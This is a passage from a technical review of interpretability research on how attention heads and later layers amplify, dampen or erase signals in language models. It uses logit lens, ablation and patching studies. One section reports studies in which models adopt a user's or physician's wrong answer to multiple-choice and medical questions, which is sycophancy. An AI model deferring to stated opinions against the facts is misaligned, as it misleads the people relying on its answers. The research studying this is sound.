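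In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the logits of both answers barely moved for the first 15 layers, rose slowly until about layer 20, and gained roughly half of their final value in the last layer. The gap between them did not necessarily jump in that layer too. The formula that Dotsinski and colleagues give for their lens also leaves out normalisation, so a residual stream with a larger norm in the last layer could have raised both logits by itself.

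A search for a small group of decisive heads in Llama 3.1 8B found none. One head in layer 27 strongly favoured the false answer, while support for the fact was spread across many heads. Switching off that head, or boosting the two heads that most strongly supported the fact, raised the fact's share only from 15% to 22%. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference from Pythia-6.9B, because Llama is not much larger. Either more heads contribute to the answer in Llama, or the logit lens missed the important ones.

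A head's role may change even within one model. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which heads that favoured the prompt and those that favoured memory could switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. A list of important heads from one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence about another set. Li and colleagues also found that the effects of several interventions do not always add up.

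### Correct examples against misleading ones

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) studied what happens when a pattern in the prompt conflicts with what a model learned in training. The researchers showed 11 models a series of labelled examples, such as reviews marked positive or negative, and asked for the label of a new one. The labels were all correct in one version of the prompt, while in the other each class always had the same wrong label.

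They used the logit lens to read a label after each layer and measured accuracy on 14 datasets. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at what they call a critical layer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with the right examples and fall with the wrong ones.

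Halawi and colleagues call this decline overthinking. When the prompt contained wrong examples, the answer read from GPT-J after layer 16 was more accurate than its final answer on all but one dataset. On some inputs, the gap must therefore have reversed, favouring the true label after layer 16 and a wrong one at the end. Accuracy measures only how often the true label leads, so it can't show how large the lead was before it disappeared.

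To find out which components caused the reversal, they set the outputs of GPT-J's late heads, late MLPs or both to zero. The average accuracies were:

| Removed after layer 16 | With wrong examples | With right examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

In GPT-J, late attention caused nearly all of the accuracy loss that early stopping would have avoided. The results of the same test were much less clear in GPT-NeoX-20B, where none of the removals changed accuracy with wrong examples by as much as one percentage point.

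They then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class. Using only a toy task about vegetables, sports and animals, they chose five such heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. Removing these heads narrowed the accuracy difference between right and wrong examples by 39% on average across the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads did little. This is strong evidence that the heads matter, because they were chosen on a different task. But most of the difference remained. When only half of the examples had wrong labels, removing the heads narrowed the difference by just 15% on average and widened it on some datasets.

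On the toy task, the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's. That number overstates their direct effect because Halawi and colleagues normalised each head's output separately, which enlarges even a tiny vector to standard size. The 6.5 therefore can't be combined with the 39% to calculate a gain.

### A user's wrong opinion

More recent studies replace the wrong examples with a user's wrong opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put sentences like "I believe the right answer is B" before multiple-choice questions from MMLU, always naming a wrong option. Seven models chose the user's wrong option 64% of the time on average.

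In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed no clear preference between the right letter and the user's letter in the first ten layers. The runs with and without the user's opinion diverged at layers 16 to 19, and by about layer 19 the user's letter was ahead. With the opinion in the prompt, the right letter never had a strong lead, so the gap jumped late towards the wrong answer instead of reversing as it did in GPT-J.

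Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found similar jumps on medical licensing questions. They added a hint after each question, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B". A wrong hint from a physician reduced accuracy to between 15% and 34% on questions that the three models otherwise answered correctly. The hinted letter took a lasting lead at layer 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. When the same hint came from a less qualified person, the hinted letter never took the lead in Gemma, on average.

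Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the correct answer from the model. They trained a classifier on runs without hints to identify the correct letter. In Gemma, on questions where the hint changed the answer, the classifier's accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5% after the jump. But when a model answers correctly, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to write, so the classifier may have learned to identify the upcoming letter instead. One of their examples also counts against erasure, because Gemma worked out the right laboratory values in its written reasoning and then chose an option that contradicted them.

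They also measured how the hint changed the residual stream at the jump layer. Adding the change measured on a question to the same question's run without the hint switched 63 to 82% of answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average change over all questions worked no better than adding a random vector. This may be because the hint moves the answer from C to B on one question and from A to D on another, so much of the change could cancel in the average.

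A late jump in the lens can begin with an earlier component. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares lens readings with patching, which copies internal states from one run into another. In a 32-layer model, the lens showed the model retrieving an answer from layer 17 onwards, but patching started to affect the answer around layer 12.

The study identifies ten heads in layers 0 to 16 that carry the user's opinion and ten in layers 17 to 31 that retrieve the answer. Attention therefore contributes both before and after the answer becomes visible, through a small fraction of the model's heads. An early opinion head in such a model could have a gain well above 1.

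### When does a model settle on an answer?

Late jumps also occur when nothing in the prompt favours a wrong answer. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave four models ordinary multiple-choice questions and ranked the option letters after each layer with the logit lens. They looked for the layer where the average rank of the model's eventual answer improved most. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the lens gave these accuracies:

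| Model | Layer of the jump | Before the jump | After the jump | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

The size of the jump is more informative than its existence, because every model must have a layer where the rank improves most. Qwen3-4B's answers had essentially settled by layer 25, while the other three models improved by another 8 to 17 percentage points. On a set of graduate-level questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 41% after the jump to 32% at the end, although that result comes from only 100 questions. Aravindan and Kejriwal did not separate attention from MLPs, so their experiment doesn't show which produced the jumps.

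The jump may partly reflect when the model turns its choice into a letter. When Aravindan and Kejriwal labelled the options with roman numerals instead of letters, Qwen's jump stayed at layer 25 but became less sharp. On one dataset, accuracy with roman numerals rose from 57% after the jump to 77% at the end, compared with a rise from 70% to 72% with letters.

The location of the jump in Llama 3.1 8B supports this explanation. The jump came at layers 16 to 19 when the prompt included a user's opinion, at layer 17 when it included a physician's hint, and usually at layer 18 when there was no conflict. These layers more likely make the leading option readable as a letter, whichever option that is, because a jump that resolved a conflict between knowledge and social pressure would not be expected on ordinary questions.

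*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* divides the process in a similar way. Using the tuned lens, its researchers found that the valid options rise to the top of the vocabulary in roughly the first half of a model, and that the model chooses between them in the second half. They checked this in Pythia-6.9B by copying the stream from a question about sentiment into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they copied the stream at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one.

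On the sentiment task, Pythia-6.9B's average reading favoured "positive" until the last layer. A researcher following one negative review could therefore see the gap favour the wrong answer through most of the model and reverse at the end. In the early layers, the gap would reflect a fixed preference for "positive" rather than anything about the review.

The depth at which a prediction settles also varies with the kind of word. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, words like "the" first reached the top rank at about layer 5 and one-token facts at about layer 15. For three-token facts, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. A gap measured at the first token of "New York City" would therefore grow at a much later layer than one measured at the last.

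*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the logit lens on models that reason in writing before they answer. The answer's probability was close to chance in early layers, rose through the middle layers and often jumped near the end. Removing the answer's direction from the stream changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases, in a 32-billion-parameter model on one logic task. The model was therefore using the information that the lens detected, although the paper cautions against a general rule that late layers decide the answer.

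*Hidden Commitment* (2026) reports a much earlier start. On 30 prompts with two possible readings, the gap between the first tokens of the two answers opened at a median layer of 4.5. A separate measure of which reading the model had adopted didn't respond until layer 11. One head in layer 11 restored about 65% of that internal state in a patching test on 14 pairs of prompts, which the study calls preliminary. The test measured the internal state, not the final gap, and lens readings from layer 4 or 5 are unreliable, so these results are only weak evidence that the models had already chosen a reading.

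### Can many layers share the decision?

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, argues that the difference between right and wrong answers may build up from many small contributions. Marín added either the right or the wrong one-token answer to 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, then compared the two tokens' lens scores at the position of the added token. In LLaMA-2 13B, after a wrong answer, the wrong token's lead over the right one peaked at about 2.4 logits, 85% of the way through the model, and shrank somewhat before the end. Marín notes that the model may simply have been conforming to a word already in its input.

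Marín then replaced the residual stream at one layer of the wrong-answer run with the stream from the right-answer run. In LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, no group of layers consistently restored the right token, which seems to suggest that no single layer is responsible.

However, this result is hard to reconcile with the design of the test. The two runs contain the same question and differ only in the last token, which earlier positions can't attend to. Replacing the whole stream at the last position should therefore reproduce the right-answer run exactly, at any layer. Marín excluded a third model as faulty because the right token recovered at every layer, but that is what this test should produce. The failure in the other two models more likely comes from a problem with the patching than from a decision shared by many layers.

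### How much do the lens and the size of the model matter?

Some of the sharpness in these paths comes from the choice of score. Suppose the gap between two options rises by 1 logit in each of eight layers, from −4 to +4. The ranking changes in a single step, when the gap crosses zero. If the two options share all the probability, the eventual winner's probability rises from 2% to 98%, and about 80% of that change happens in the middle four layers. Aravindan and Kejriwal used ranks and Joswin and colleagues used probabilities, and both scores would make steady growth in the gap look more like a jump.

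Wang and colleagues subtracted the lowest of the four options' logits from each option's logit, then divided by the range of the four. If the right letter has the highest logit and the user's letter the lowest, their scores are 1 and 0 whether the gap is 0.1 logits or 5. The scores show which answer leads, but the gap can grow without changing them.

The type of lens seems to matter less in late layers. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* found that the tuned lens agreed with the logit lens, and calls the logit lens a conservative estimate of when a model settles on an answer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, the tuned lens showed the valid options at the top at nearly the same layer where patching began to change the type of answer.

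The effect of model size is unclear. Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that larger models choose earlier, because the jump came at 80% of the depth in their 2B model and 56% in their 8B model. However, their four models come from four families, and within the Qwen 2.5 family, Hu and colleagues' lens measures moved slightly the other way. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* also found that training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning strengthened the late rise much more at 32B than at 7B. But overthinking appeared in all of Halawi and colleagues' models, from 410 million to 20 billion parameters.

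## How do later layers respond when a head is changed or removed?

Researchers can test directly whether later layers amplify a head by changing the head and measuring how much the output changes. Most have done this by removing components, and later layers usually made up for part of the loss. The total effect was then smaller than the direct effect, so the gain was below 1. This suggests dilution, but a model may behave differently with a head removed than with the head working normally.

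### Removing a whole attention layer

McGrath and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and let the rest of the model run. Then they measured how much this changed each later attention layer's and MLP's contribution to the logit of the original top token.

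If d_l is a later component's contribution before the replacement and d′_l its contribution afterwards, the total compensation is

$$C = \sum_{l}\,(d'_l - d_l)$$

Ignoring normalisation, replacing a layer that had contributed d to the logit lowers the logit by d − C, where C is the compensation from later layers. Without compensation, the logit drops by d, so the gain (the drop divided by d) is 1.

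In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. Many late MLPs had been lowering the top token's logit, and they lowered it by less once the replaced attention layer no longer raised it.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, a gain of about 0.3. The response was roughly proportional to the loss. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers' contributions changed. This measures how predictable the response was across prompts, not how much of the logit it restored.

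Later attention layers contributed more to the response when the replaced attention layer was early. When the attention layer at layer 23 was replaced, nearly all of the response came from later MLPs cancelling less of that layer's output, so they must have been cancelling much of it in the original run.

These results are for whole attention layers, not single heads. Later layers might compensate fully for some heads in a layer and not at all for others. Replacing all of a layer's heads at once is also a much larger disturbance than changing one.

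### Removing single heads

Researchers first saw self-repair in individual heads of GPT-2 small. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three late heads, which they called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, others, which they called backup name movers, started copying the name. Two other heads, which normally lower the name's logit, lowered it by less.

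*Copy Suppression* (2023) found that those two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair. One of them lowers the logit of whatever token the model is already about to predict. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so this head suppresses it less. The backup heads work differently.

The name "backup heads" may be misleading. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also copy names on ordinary text in an intact model. The backup heads also copied the name when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One possible explanation is that the stream contains a signal that a name is needed, and the name movers cancel this signal once they have supplied one, leaving no signal for the later backup heads to respond to. If so, the backup heads do not dilute the name movers in a normal run, although they hide much of the effect of removing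 the name movers.

It is unclear why a model would learn to compensate. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but the Chinchilla model compensated even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several families of models running on ordinary text, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens. For many heads in the later layers, the average gain was between 0 and 1 on the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects.

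The response varied enormously around those averages. On some tokens, later components did almost nothing, and on others they overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. One head in layer 20 of Pythia-410M often had a sizeable direct effect, but that effect barely predicted what happened when the researchers removed the head, so a single gain describes such a head poorly.

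Rushing and Nanda estimate that the final normalisation repairs roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. When a head strongly raises the right token's score, its output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream. Removing that output shortens the stream, so the normalisation scales up what remains. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the stream became shorter on 91% of the selected tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, 99% when it was replaced with the head's average output, and 100% when it was set to zero.

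A few MLP neurons provide much of the remaining compensation for a removed head. In Llama-7B, the single most responsive neuron in the last MLP often made up for a tenth or more of one head's direct effect. Many such neurons had been counteracting the head, and their opposing output weakened after its removal. But the neurons involved changed with the text. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens.

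### Did the intact model dilute the head?

A gain below 1 can come from a counterweight, which always writes against the head in proportion to the head's output, or from an emergency backup, which writes nothing until that output almost disappears. Suppose that a head contributes 1.0 to the logit gap directly, but removing it lowers the gap by only 0.6:

| Head's output | Counterweight writes | Head and counterweight | Backup writes | Head and backup |
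|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Normal | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Halved | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Removing the head gives a gain of 0.6 in both cases, but only the counterweight dilutes the head's effect in a normal run. Halving or doubling the head's output distinguishes the two cases.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used this kind of graded test on four newer models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which were asked whether short factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the answer. Although these are neurons rather than heads, the same question about later layers applies.

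The researchers paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. They then moved the neurons' activations in steps from their normal values towards their values on the other statement. The dose, λ, is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway between the two and −1 at the other statement's value. For each later component r, they measured how much it contributed to the gap between the right and wrong answers, and they found a nearly straight line:

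$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A negative slope γ means that the component supports the right answer more as the neurons' signal weakens, so it damps the neurons' effect. A positive slope means that the component reinforces that effect.

Lines fitted to three doses explained 65 to 91% of the variation at two other doses, depending on the model. An emergency backup would have produced a flat stretch followed by a rise. Fitting a curve instead did not meaningfully change the slopes.

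Of the 81 later components tested, 52 had a reliably negative slope (damping) and 16 a reliably positive one (reinforcement). These components were chosen because their weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "lie", so the ratio doesn't show that damping is three times as common as reinforcement in general. Where checked, the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. This is probably because swapping in a value from a closely matched statement barely changes the length of the residual stream vector.

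Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair occurs because later parts of the model already work against the right answer in the normal run, and this opposition eases when the earlier signal is weakened. In Gemma, one neuron in layer 38 worked against the right answer by 2.1 logits in the normal run (summed over a true and a false statement). As they weakened and then reversed the earlier signal, the same neuron began to support the right answer, by as much as 3.9 logits. They also reanalysed the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten later heads they could test fitted a line, all with negative slopes.

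A component with a negative slope doesn't necessarily oppose the head in a normal run, however. A different kind of backup could write 0 when the head is normal, 0.2 when the head's output is halved and 0.4 when it is gone. This backup has the same slope as the counterweight but cancels nothing in the normal run. A component works against the right answer at the normal dose when own + γ is negative. That sum was negative for the main example in each of the four models, but it may not be negative for every component with a negative slope.

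The straight lines do show that later layers respond to small changes in the head's output as well as to its removal. If the output fell by a tenth on an ordinary prompt, either the counterweight or the gradual backup would make up 40% of the difference. The gain for small variations is therefore 0.6 in both cases.

### Layers that correct the layer before

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for layers that oppose each other, without removing anything. They ran seven families of models on about 100,000 tokens of text and computed the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the residual stream and what every other layer adds.

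In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write vectors that partly opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two vectors have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The effect developed during pretraining and was strongest in the first two thirds of each model. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

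GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. GPT-2 small self-repairs through its backup name movers, so self-repair does not require neighbouring layers to correct each other in this way.

The researchers also scaled one layer's output from zero to twice its normal size before the next layer read it. The cosine fell almost linearly as the output grew. When the output was zero, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing output, especially in the early layers. A layer that opposed the previous layer's output in a normal run therefore often replaced part of that output when it was removed.

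MLPs seem to make most of the corrections. Their outputs opposed those of the preceding MLP and attention step, whereas attention outputs tended to agree with one another.

A layer can shrink some parts of what the previous layer wrote and amplify others, though. Patrawala and colleagues used the next layer's Jacobian to estimate how that layer responds to additions in different directions. They examined the 50 directions that contributed most to a layer's output, which together accounted for a little over 15% of its variance. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the responses clustered around −1, meaning the next layer cancels the addition completely, and 0.5, meaning it adds half as much again.

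Suppose one head in such a layer writes 0.4 along a direction with a response of −1, and another writes 0.4 along a direction with a response of 0.5. One layer later, the first head's contribution is 0 and the second's is 0.6. The next layer can therefore dilute or amplify a head's contribution depending on the direction in which the head writes.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several interpretations and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. For example, the token "202" in "1,808,202" might at first bring up "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They did not test this idea. Their measurements also cover whole layers, so they don't show how much of the cancelled material affected the gap between any two candidate words.

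### Small changes and thresholds

A head's attention often shifts a little between one prompt and the next, which slightly changes what the head writes. Its output rarely drops from full to nothing. Several experiments have tested how changes of different sizes travel through a model.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts' residual streams after the first layer and blended them in 50 steps. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". At each step, they inserted the blend at the last position and measured how far the final residual stream had moved.

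For pairs of very different prompts, the final stream hardly moved at first, then changed abruptly, and then hardly moved again. The researchers call the flat parts stable regions. The logit gap between the two prompts' top predictions changed in much the same way in the three pairs where they also tracked it. For pairs with similar meanings, the curves were nearly straight.

The same layers have low gain in a stable region and high gain at a boundary. As a made-up example, suppose the first 40% of the path produces 5% of the change in the gap, the next 20% produces 90%, and the last 40% produces the remaining 5%. Compared with a steady change along the path, a small step has an eighth of the effect in the flat parts and 4.5 times the effect at the boundary.

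The boundaries became sharper during training and were sharper in larger Qwen2 and OLMo models. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines. So the layers of a trained model can turn a small difference into a large one, but only if the stream is already near a boundary. A head that pushes the stream across the boundary may then change the output, but other components brought the stream that close, and a similar push from another head might have had the same effect.

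These curves and the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found can both be right, because a small part of a curve can look straight. Janiak and colleagues changed the whole stream at the last position, while Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two neurons and, for the fits, stayed within those neurons' normal range. One head's output is usually closer in scale to the changes Ahmad and colleagues made.

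The direction of a change matters as well as its size. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned the stream in layer 2 towards chosen directions without changing its length, then recorded how far the stream had moved by the second-to-last layer. Some directions were random, and others came from pairs of sentences that differed in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

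Small turns again had little effect. In Gemma-2-9B, turning the residual stream towards wealth or gender changed it more in later layers than turning it by the same angle in a random direction. A head that writes a meaningful concept may therefore have more influence than random noise of the same size.

The researchers also tested mixtures of two concepts. They modelled the response to a change v as a function of

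$$\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p$$

where each f is a concept's direction and each w is the model's sensitivity to it. If p is 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as a change of equal length along one of them. If p is larger, the mixture has less effect. Concept directions gave a p of about 2.3 across six models, while random directions gave about 2.

That difference is modest, since with p at 2.3 the even mixture has to be only about 5% larger, a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/2.3), to have the same effect. Single directions differed much more. By one measure of the change in the output probabilities, the most influential direction had about 70 times the effect of the least influential one. However, these measurements count any change, so they don't show whether it favoured one candidate or the other.

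### When an MLP amplifies an error

A threshold can also lie inside a single MLP. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found an example in Llama-3.2-3B. They predicted the average stream of each common token by replacing the model's attention weights with averages over a large collection of text. Their predictions had small errors from the start, and these grew 17-fold in one early layer. Attention in that layer enlarged them by only 6%, and the MLP caused the rest of the growth.

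In this MLP, each of the 8,192 hidden units has a gate that controls how much of the unit's value passes through. A gate responds almost linearly to small changes, but a larger change can push it into a range where it responds very differently. About 25 gates produced 95% of the growth that a linear response could not explain, compared with 0.1% for the same number of randomly chosen gates.

When the researchers shrank the error before it entered the layer, most of the amplification disappeared. A small error in the original direction grew 1.6-fold, and a small random one grew 1.2-fold. An experiment with only small errors would not have shown the 17-fold growth.

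However, no head wrote this error, which was the difference between an artificial average and the true average. It was also large, at 36% of the average stream's length, and much of the growth occurred on a few punctuation marks and function words. In GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen-3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same measurement gave a factor of about 1 at every layer. The example shows that a few gates can amplify a change enormously, but the results from the other four models don't suggest that this is common.

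### An injection test

These experiments suggest a better test of a single head than removing it. A researcher can multiply the head's output on a given prompt, a, by a factor k by adding (k − 1)a to the stream immediately after the head, then let all later components run normally. Setting k to 0 removes the head, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles its output.

Let g(k) be the final logit gap, w the direction that separates the two candidates and σ the normalisation factor from the original run. The gain between two steps is

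$$\text{gain}(k \to k') = \frac{g(k') - g(k)}{(k'-k)\,(a\cdot w)/\sigma}$$

Suppose the head's direct contribution is 0.5 and the normal gap is 4. The results might look like one of these:

| Head's output | Damping | Amplification | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 3.8 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| Half | 3.9 | 3.25 | −1.9 |
| Normal | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| One and a half times | 4.1 | 4.75 | 4.1 |
| Double | 4.2 | 5.5 | 4.2 |

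The gain is 0.4 at every step in the damping column and 3 at every step in the amplification column. In the threshold column, it is almost 24 at the step from half to normal and 0.4 at every other step. Removing the head would give a gain of 12 in the threshold column, which matches none of the steps in that column.

In a related experiment, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output back into the stream that the same head reads. One head in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium then contributed less to the right token, and the reduction was proportional to the amount added. Other heads contributed more. This experiment measures how a head responds to its own output, whereas the injection test measures how everything after the head responds.

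The steps should stay within the range of the head's output on ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses levelled off when they pushed the neurons' signal beyond a full reversal, and Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer became less able to correct its predecessor once they more than doubled the predecessor's output. A gain measured at ten times the normal output might not apply to the model in practice.

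The test also needs random changes of equal size for comparison. The simplest is a random vector with the same norm as a, but in a stream with 4,096 entries its cosine with w is typically about 1/64. Its direct effect is therefore close to zero, which makes its gain meaningless, so the comparison has to use the change in logits.

A closer match keeps the part of a that lies along w and replaces the rest with a random vector of the same length at right angles to w. The head's output and this substitute have the same length and the same direct effect. If both have a gain of 3, the later layers amplify any push towards that candidate, so the amplification isn't specific to this head. If the head's output has a gain of 3 and the substitute a gain of 1, the later layers are responding to something the head writes other than the part along w.

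Even that result could just mean that models respond more to meaningful directions than to random ones, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found. A more demanding comparison would use the same head's outputs on unrelated prompts, rescaled to the same length, or the outputs of other heads in the layer.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) show in *Detecting the Disturbance* why the test should also include an unrelated question. They added vectors for various concepts to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. Strong injections at the first layer raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19, which looked like detection. But the same injections raised it by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer was plainly no, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment, so they had made "yes" more likely whatever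 the question was.

Their other results show that an injected vector's size relative to the stream matters. When they injected a vector into one of ten sentences at an early layer, the model could identify the right sentence up to 88% of the time, but beyond layer 8 it did no better than chance. They attribute this partly to later layers weakening the vector before the model can use it. However, they used the same range of vector lengths at every layer, and this model's stream is far shorter in the early layers. Going by the lengths in *Time in the Residual Stream*, a vector of length 5 would be about seven times as long as the average stream at the start and about 5% as long at the end. Scaling a head's own output avoids this problem because the size of each change depends on what the head normally writes at that layer.

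The test should cover many prompts, including some where the two candidates are nearly tied and some where one is far ahead. If the gain is high only near a tie, averaging over all prompts would falsely suggest that later layers always amplify the head slightly. Plotting the gain against the original gap between the candidates would show whether later layers amplify the head in general or only when the model is close to changing its answer.

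## Why is it hard to credit a behaviour to one head?

If changing a head's output changes the logit gap on a set of prompts, the head matters on those prompts. That the head causes the behaviour is a stronger claim. Other heads may have computed the information that this head passes on, or they could have produced the same behaviour without it. The measured effect also depends on how the researcher changed the head, and it may not hold if the model is retrained.

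### Later heads can erase an early head's output

Direct logit attribution credits a head with the vector it wrote, as if nothing later removed that vector. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, describe a head for which this is badly wrong. It is in the first layer of a small four-layer model. To follow its output b, they measured how much of it the residual stream x still contained at each later point:

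$$PR(x, b) = \frac{x\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

This projection ratio is about 1 when the stream contains the head's vector at full size, and 0 when it contains nothing along that direction. Across 300 text samples, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its vector and stayed there through the second layer. It then fell almost to 0 at the third layer's attention step, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed 91% of the vector in the median case.

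Those six heads might have written in that direction regardless of what the first head did. To check, the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the stream that the six heads used to compute their values, and changed nothing else. The ratio after the third layer's attention step was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure was a response to the first head's output.

Attribution is misleading for a head like this. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and attribution credits the early head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But the credit stayed the same when the researchers fed the head unrelated text. Its output happens to point towards the unembedding vector for "bottom", whatever the prompt. The heads with the highest attributions on the same prompts did depend on the text.

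On ordinary text, the erasing heads removed an average of 0.61 logits for each logit attributed to the early head. If nothing else responded, the early head's gain would be about 0.4. The early head may still be useful, because second-layer components can read its vector before the third layer removes it.

This is one head in a very small model, so it doesn't show how common full erasure is. Patrawala and colleagues did find partial cancellation between neighbouring layers in much larger models. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and checking attributions against patching, which means copying in the head's output from another run.

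Path patching is more specific because it lets the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the values of one later head or the final logits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that this distinguishes a head that works through a later component from one whose direct effect a later component boosts or cancels.

Suppose that replacing a head's output lowers the gap by 1.5. The head may contribute 0.5 directly while a later head adds 1.0 in response, or the later head may supply the whole 1.5. Ordinary patching gives 1.5 in both cases. Patching only the direct path to the logits gives 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second, and only the first case is amplification of the head's own direct effect. If later heads erase a head's output, the head's direct effect and its effect through those later heads would have opposite signs and similar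 sizes.

### One head copies the name, but others choose it

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the study of GPT-2 small in which name movers copy "Mary" to the output, introduced path patching. In sentences of this kind, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 logits.

The researchers worked backwards from the logits. They first patched the path from each head to the output and found the three name movers, which give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. They then patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four more heads, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John). These heads steer the name movers away from "John". They get their information from the second "John", where earlier heads have recorded that the name is a repeat.

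Direct attribution credits the name movers because they write the name. But a name mover copies whichever name it attends to, and the earlier heads direct its attention to "Mary". Which heads get the credit therefore depends on whether a researcher asks which ones write the answer or which ones determine it. The full circuit, the group of components that together perform the task, has 26 heads in seven classes, including the two that lower the right name's score and the backups that take over when other heads are removed.

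Wang and colleagues counted routes through MLPs as direct and excluded only routes through other heads. Their direct effects therefore differ from those used to define gain, and dividing by them would hide any amplification by MLPs.

The circuit was judged by whether it performs the task as well as the whole model, includes every head the model uses, and leaves out heads that contribute nothing. It did much better than a simpler circuit but failed the most demanding tests.

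Longer chains require patching along several steps at once. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, did this in a model with two encoder and two decoder layers that learned to apply made-up rules to sequences of symbols. They followed information about a symbol's position from one head into the values of a second, and from there into the keys of the head that writes the answer. Several of these heads had near-duplicates, so the researchers removed the heads and their duplicates together when testing whether the chain carried the information. They concentrated on a "minimal sufficient circuit", which is one set of heads that can do the task but may not be the only one.

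### Contributions do not always add up

Suppose a model's gap is 4 with two heads working and 0 with neither. The heads could produce that gap in different ways:

| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed | Heads act independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the second | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Loss from removing one head | 0 | 4 | 2 |
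| Rise from restoring one head | 4 | 0 | 2 |

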